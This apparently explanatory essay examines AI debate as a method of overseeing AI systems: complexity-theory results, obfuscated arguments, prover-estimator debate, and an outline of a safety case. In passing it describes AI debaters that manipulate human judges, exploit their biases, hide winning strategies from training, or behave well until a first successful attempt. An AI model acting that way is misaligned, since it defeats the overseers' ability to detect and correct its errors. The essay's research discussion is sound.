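Yudkowsky's model has only one speaker, whereas a debate has an opponent who can search just as hard for a reply. Irving and colleagues thought one short sentence was unlikely to take control of a person's mind, so the opponent would have time to point out the attempt and win. But they acknowledged that an AI system might behave well until the first successful attempt, which might come without warning.

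Ngo accepted Yudkowsky's argument and thought it was a reason to try debate, which might raise the complexity of the arguments that people can reliably evaluate. He expected debate to fail eventually, but hoped that by then people would have used it to find a method that works for stronger systems. He had no strong intuition about whether this hope was justified. On this view, proponents only have to extrapolate from human advocates to debaters good enough to help find the next method, not to arbitrarily strong debaters.

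Developers might also try to keep debaters at about human level, where human precedents would apply more directly. Another commenter warned that this could be harder than it sounds, quoting Yudkowsky's earlier remark that it is easier to build a Go program that beats a great historical player than one that imitates his play perfectly.

### One path through the tree

Theorists of AI debate have another reason to distrust human precedents, since the game they study differs from human debate. Elasky said in 2026 that many former debaters expect their experience to carry over. He had only recently understood why much of it doesn't.

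Tournament speakers and trial lawyers present a whole case. In the theory of AI debate, the full case may be far too large to present, so the debaters follow a single path through the tree of possible arguments. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, shows how much difference this makes.

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size, such as its square or cube. Working alone, the program can solve only problems in the class P. If a debater gives it a short proof to check, it can solve problems in the larger class NP. A completed sudoku, for example, is easy to check even when the puzzle is hard to solve.

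With two debaters taking turns, Alice has the right answer if there is a statement she can make such that, whatever Bob replies, there is another statement she can make, and so on until the judge agrees with her. In symbols,

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1,

where *q* is the question, the *x*s are the statements, *H* is the judge's verdict, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". The judge never examines the alternatives that the debaters passed over. If both play perfectly, the one path they follow leads to the right verdict.

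If the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, the debate game can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that need only a limited amount of memory. One example is working out who would win a game of Go with a fixed limit on the number of moves.

| What the judge receives | Problems the judge can settle in theory |
|---|---|
| The question alone | P |
| One short proof | NP |
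| Complete written arguments from debaters with limited computing power | MA |
| One path through the tree, from debaters with unlimited computing power | PSPACE |
| The same, plus answers from saved copies of the debaters | NEXP |

A reader of Barnes and Christiano's 2020 update wanted debaters to write out their arguments in full. In a reply that Elasky cited, Barnes wrote that doing so "gives us MA, not PSPACE as originally hoped". MA, short for Merlin and Arthur, is the class of problems for which Merlin can write out a proof that Arthur checks quickly, using random numbers and with a small chance of error. It lies inside PSPACE, and theorists generally expect it to be much smaller.

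Barnes expected people to run debates in roughly this way nevertheless. If they do, trials and tournaments are a better guide to actual AI debates than the theory suggests, because in all three each side has to fit its whole case into the time or space available.

A jury also hears the whole trial, but an ideal judge may be able to skip most of a debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies how few bits of the transcript a judge needs to inspect to reach the correct verdict.

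Irving and colleagues called the PSPACE result an analogy. Their imaginary judge is a program that applies its rules without error, so the result does not address Tyre's and Yudkowsky's objections about biased or manipulable people. The result also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and the OpenAI experiments showed how much depends on that assumption.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

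A dishonest debater can build an argument that both debaters know is wrong, although neither knows where the mistake is. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument and illustrated it with prime numbers.

Suppose two debaters are asked whether 91 is prime. If an odd number *p* is prime, dividing 2<sup>*p*−1</sup> by *p* leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2<sup>90</sup> by 91 leaves 64, so 91 is not prime, although this test doesn't reveal its factors. A number that isn't prime always has a factor, other than 1, no larger than its square root, which for 91 is about 9.5. The dishonest debater argues that 91 is prime because it has no factor from 2 to 5 and none from 6 to 9. The honest debater tries a few divisions, finds that 7 divides 91, and challenges the second claim.

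Now suppose the number has 617 digits. A similar test still quickly shows that it isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. The honest debater knows that one of the liar's two ranges contains a factor and has to guess which. The liar then divides the chosen range in two, and the honest debater has to guess again. After ten guesses, the chance that the remaining range contains the factor is about one in 1,000. The debate will almost certainly end on a true claim, and the liar will win.

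Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this trick to succeed, because the honest debater could probably teach the judge to distrust it. They were more worried about physics, where they could build obfuscated arguments for every question they had been studying. In an earlier debate, Barnes played both sides of a question about water squirting from two pipes. She was fairly sure that, without friction, the water from both would travel equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But when she played the liar, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe would squirt farther, and she couldn't find the mistake in that argument when she played the honest debater.

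In their recipe for such arguments, a liar defending a false answer *F* picks a related statement *A* that has an even chance of being true, and claims both "*A*" and "*A* implies *F*". Exactly one of these claims is false. If *A* is true, it cannot imply something false, and if *A* is false, the first claim is wrong. The liar can defend each claim in the same way with two more. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, only one of which is false.

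The judge cannot just side with a debater who says there must be a mistake somewhere, because a liar can say the same about a long argument that is correct. Human experts have a related difficulty. Barnes and Christiano thought that experts are often justifiably 90% confident of an answer but unable to give a layperson an argument they can check step by step, because the experts' confidence comes partly from experience. A court can let a qualified expert give an opinion and leave the jury to decide how far to trust it, but AI debate was supposed to make that kind of trust unnecessary.

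Ngo was not too discouraged. The physics puzzles were deliberately counterintuitive and sometimes confused people with physics doctorates, so he thought experts might learn to refute the misleading arguments after a few weeks' practice. The debaters also couldn't run experiments to test predictions. He added that the OpenAI team wanted debate to reveal everything a model knows, while preventing a catastrophe might require only enough of the truth to see it coming.

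### A debater who estimates probabilities

Since then, theorists have looked for rules under which an honest debater can win without finding a hidden flaw. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, proposes rules under which the honest debater needs only a manageable number of steps, even if the dishonest one can use exponentially many. But the debaters must write out a complete argument that a person could check. For a large piece of software, that would mean documentation explaining how and why every part works.

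*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to following a single path but gives the debaters different roles, with Alice as the prover and Bob as the estimator.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability for each possible answer.
2. Alice divides the question into a few subclaims that would together settle it.
3. Bob estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true.
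4. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat the process with that subclaim, until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

Apart from a scaling factor, Alice's reward in each round is

*s* × (*z* − *p*),

where *p* is Bob's probability, *s* is +1 if Alice calls it too low, −1 if she calls it too high and 0 if she accepts it, and *z* is 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if it turns out false. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. In the last round *z* comes from human judgement. In earlier rounds it comes from Bob's own estimates for the next set of subclaims, so Alice can profit by predicting how he will contradict himself. The stakes rise each round, so that an honest Alice who finally catches Bob in an error gains more than she lost earlier.

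Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Under the old rules, Bob had to find the false one. Now he can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice calls one of these estimates too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so on average she gains nothing. Bob's inability to find the flaw no longer helps her, because she doesn't know where it is either.

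The same rule can hurt an honest Alice. If Bob gives each step of a 100-step proof a 1% chance of being wrong, those doubts could add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume stability, meaning that small errors in the subclaims' probabilities cause only proportionally small errors in the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion can have at most a probability *ρε* of being wrong, for some modest number *ρ*.

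One example is a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two-thirds of them do. Here *ρ* is 4, so if each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the claim has at most a 4% chance of being wrong. For the 100-step proof, *ρ* is 100. The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows roughly as *ρ* raised to the number of rounds, so five rounds would take on the order of 1,000 debates if *ρ* is 4, and 10 billion if it is 100.

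An honest Alice also has to know the answer to every subclaim she might need. If she doesn't, or if her argument is unstable, Bob can defeat her even though she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the error is on the side of safety, since Bob can on average keep a lying Alice from benefiting, whatever argument she uses. He needs more computing power than she does, and the extra amount grows so quickly with the number of subclaims that each round can have only a few. The July 2026 version of the paper changes the definition of stability to correct a mistake in the main theorem of an earlier preprint.

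The argument mentions courts only once. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say stability should hold in legal arguments and empirical science because both combine many pieces of uncertain evidence, but they cite no court records to support this. The claim seems right for a case with several independent witnesses, but less so for one that depends on every step being sound, such as each person's handling of a blood sample between the crime scene and the laboratory.

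Bob's job also has no close parallel in a courtroom or a tournament. He never argues for the opposite answer and resembles a bookmaker more than an opposing advocate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their game lacks the exchange of arguments and counterarguments in the 2018 proposal. As theorists get closer to solving obfuscation in this way, we can infer less about the result from the success of lawyers or students.

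### What the 2025 safety case assumes

Buhl and colleagues sketched how a developer might argue that an AI system is safe, with prover-estimator debate in mind. They imagined a system doing AI research in a data centre with no outside connection. It would work for perhaps 12 hours and send out something like a research paper, and then the developer would reset the data centre. The developer would have to show that debate training had reached a near-equilibrium, that the system makes few mistakes at that point, that continued training keeps mistakes rare once the system is in use, and that the remaining mistakes cannot add up to a disaster.

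Buhl and colleagues would tolerate a small share of errors, whereas Tyre wanted a judge who never prefers a false argument to the correct reply. Their argument still depends on several assumptions, none of which they support with evidence from courts or tournaments.

| Assumption | Support that Buhl and colleagues propose | What human precedents could add |
|---|---|---|
| The debaters do not hold back winning strategies to stop training from reinforcing them | New ways of measuring what a model has left untried, including by examining its inner workings | Very little |
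| Obfuscated arguments do not win | A mathematical proof about the rules | Examples of failure, but no assurance of success |
| Small errors in subclaims do not change the conclusion | None yet | Some idea of how often real disputes depend on long chains of evidence |
| Human judgements are good enough | Trial debates, and checks for known biases | Evidence of mistakes that judges and juries make repeatedly |
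| A few errors cannot cause great harm | Analysis of how the system could do damage | Very little, since a single wrong verdict can ruin a life |

Precedents are most relevant to the assumption about human judgement, because the judges will still be people, or models trained to imitate people, however strong the debaters become. Buhl and colleagues expected judges' random mistakes to average out over training but worried about systematic ones, such as a bias that debaters could learn to exploit. They suggested reducing these by giving judges better tools or letting debaters block claims that people tend to misjudge.

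They considered good human judgement one of the hardest parts of the safety case to establish. Judges who do well in trial debates about mathematics might do worse on questions that nobody can check. They also didn't know how much systematic error would be too much.
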